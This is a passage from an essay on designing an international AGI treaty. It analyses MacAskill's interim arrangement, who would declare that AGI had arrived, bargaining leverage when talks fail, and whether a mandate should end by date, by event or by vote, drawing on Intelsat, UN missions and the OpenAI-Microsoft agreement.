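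The project's power to license large training runs by others may be worth more than all its hardware. If the ban on unapproved runs ended with the project, every member would be free to start a large run immediately, and those that had quietly prepared would have a head start.

### "Five years after AGI or 2045"

MacAskill's interim treaty must be replaced by permanent arrangements by 2045, or five years after AGI if that comes sooner. The 2045 deadline therefore applies only if AGI arrives after 2040. If it arrives earlier, the deadline depends on when someone declares that AGI exists.

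The draft gives this task, "if necessary", to an expert committee but does not specify who would appoint it. The appointment is not on the list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States would always have. The other members would want an early declaration, but the United States would probably prefer a late one, because its share of the votes could only fall in a renegotiation that followed Intelsat's example.

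The definition would give the committee wide discretion over whether AGI had been reached. Because AGI must do almost all human work more cheaply than people, an AI that could already do all AI research might fail the test if it could not do physical work such as repairing a roof. It might also fail because it cost too much to run, and the project itself would supply most of the information about cost. A narrower test, such as whether AI could do most of the project's own research, would start the countdown to the end of the mandate closer to the point where control begins to matter.

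OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In October 2025, they agreed that independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had. A treaty could create a panel of experts, with the United States and the other founders choosing equal numbers and a chair from outside. It would need to give the panel access to the models, since a panel that saw only published results could easily be years late.

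The draft also has no rule for what happens if talks fail. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until its members had agreed on permanent ones. If MacAskill's did the same, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every proposal. But the other members could be worse off if the treaty lapsed instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States gets 70 units of benefit under the interim rules and the others get 30. If the treaty lapses, each country keeps the machines on its soil and a race begins, in which the United States gets 60 and the others 10. A deal that avoids the race saves 30 units. If the two sides split that saving equally, the United States ends up with 75 and the others with 25. The threat of collapse has shifted 5 units to the United States because it would lose less in a race.

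A deadline helps the weaker members only if missing it hurts the leading state more than it hurts them. For example, the treaty could cap each member's share of the votes at 40 percent after the deadline unless the members had agreed on something else. The United States would then have to make concessions to keep a larger share. But it would have to accept this rule at the start, when its bargaining position might already be strong.

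None of these rules would matter if the country in control no longer needed the others, and the delay that gives people time to design something better also gives that country time to become independent. If progress after AGI were slow, the United States would still want Dutch chip-making machines, foreign customers and allied money five years later, so it would have to bargain. If AGI compressed ten years of research into each calendar year, five years would bring fifty years of progress, and the project might by then make its own chip-making machines. The other members could then rely only on American goodwill, or on whatever control they still had over the machines on their own soil.

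In a separate proposal, *Idea* (2026), MacAskill puts the negotiation much earlier. Technical benchmarks and an expert panel would identify the start of an intelligence explosion. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. The pause would stop the American lead from growing while governments talked. But a month is very short. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months, even with most of the UN Charter already settled. Governments would need a nearly complete draft in advance, and the United States would have to stop just when it had the most to lose by stopping.

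### Ending by date, by event or by vote

Members can't dispute whether a fixed end date has arrived. They can plan for it, but they can also wait for it to pass, as the Nazis did in the Saar after promising the Jews one year of equality. A date chosen in advance is also likely to be wrong for a technology that changes as quickly as AI. A short mandate that members can extend, as in Eastern Slavonia, is more flexible, provided that the side asking for more time can't keep asking indefinitely.

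An event fits the arrangement's purpose better than a date. The worldwide halt described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, would end only when researchers had justified confidence that they could continue without catastrophic risk. No date could guarantee that. But someone has to judge whether the event has happened, and a long halt would give them many chances to be wrong. If a panel reviewed the evidence every year and had a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly declaring AI safe, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty years would be 64 percent. Requiring two favourable reviews in a row would cut this to about 4 percent if the mistakes were independent. The real benefit would be smaller, because a panel that misunderstood the problem one year would probably still misunderstand it the next.

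A vote lets members respond to what they have learned, but the result depends heavily on what happens if the vote fails. The UN mission in Kosovo continues unless the Security Council decides otherwise, so any permanent member can keep it going by vetoing a decision to end it. The mandate of the Board of Peace for Gaza expires unless the Council renews it, so vetoing the renewal would end the mandate.

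An AI treaty could use both rules. A ban on dangerous training by individual countries should continue until a large majority votes to lift it, because letting it lapse by accident could start a race. The project's right to train and sell frontier models should expire unless a large majority renews it, because a monopoly that lasts by default would favour whoever controls it. If the members failed to agree, nobody could lawfully train a frontier model until they did. This would give even the leading state a reason to bargain, as long as inspectors could still tell whether it was obeying the ban.
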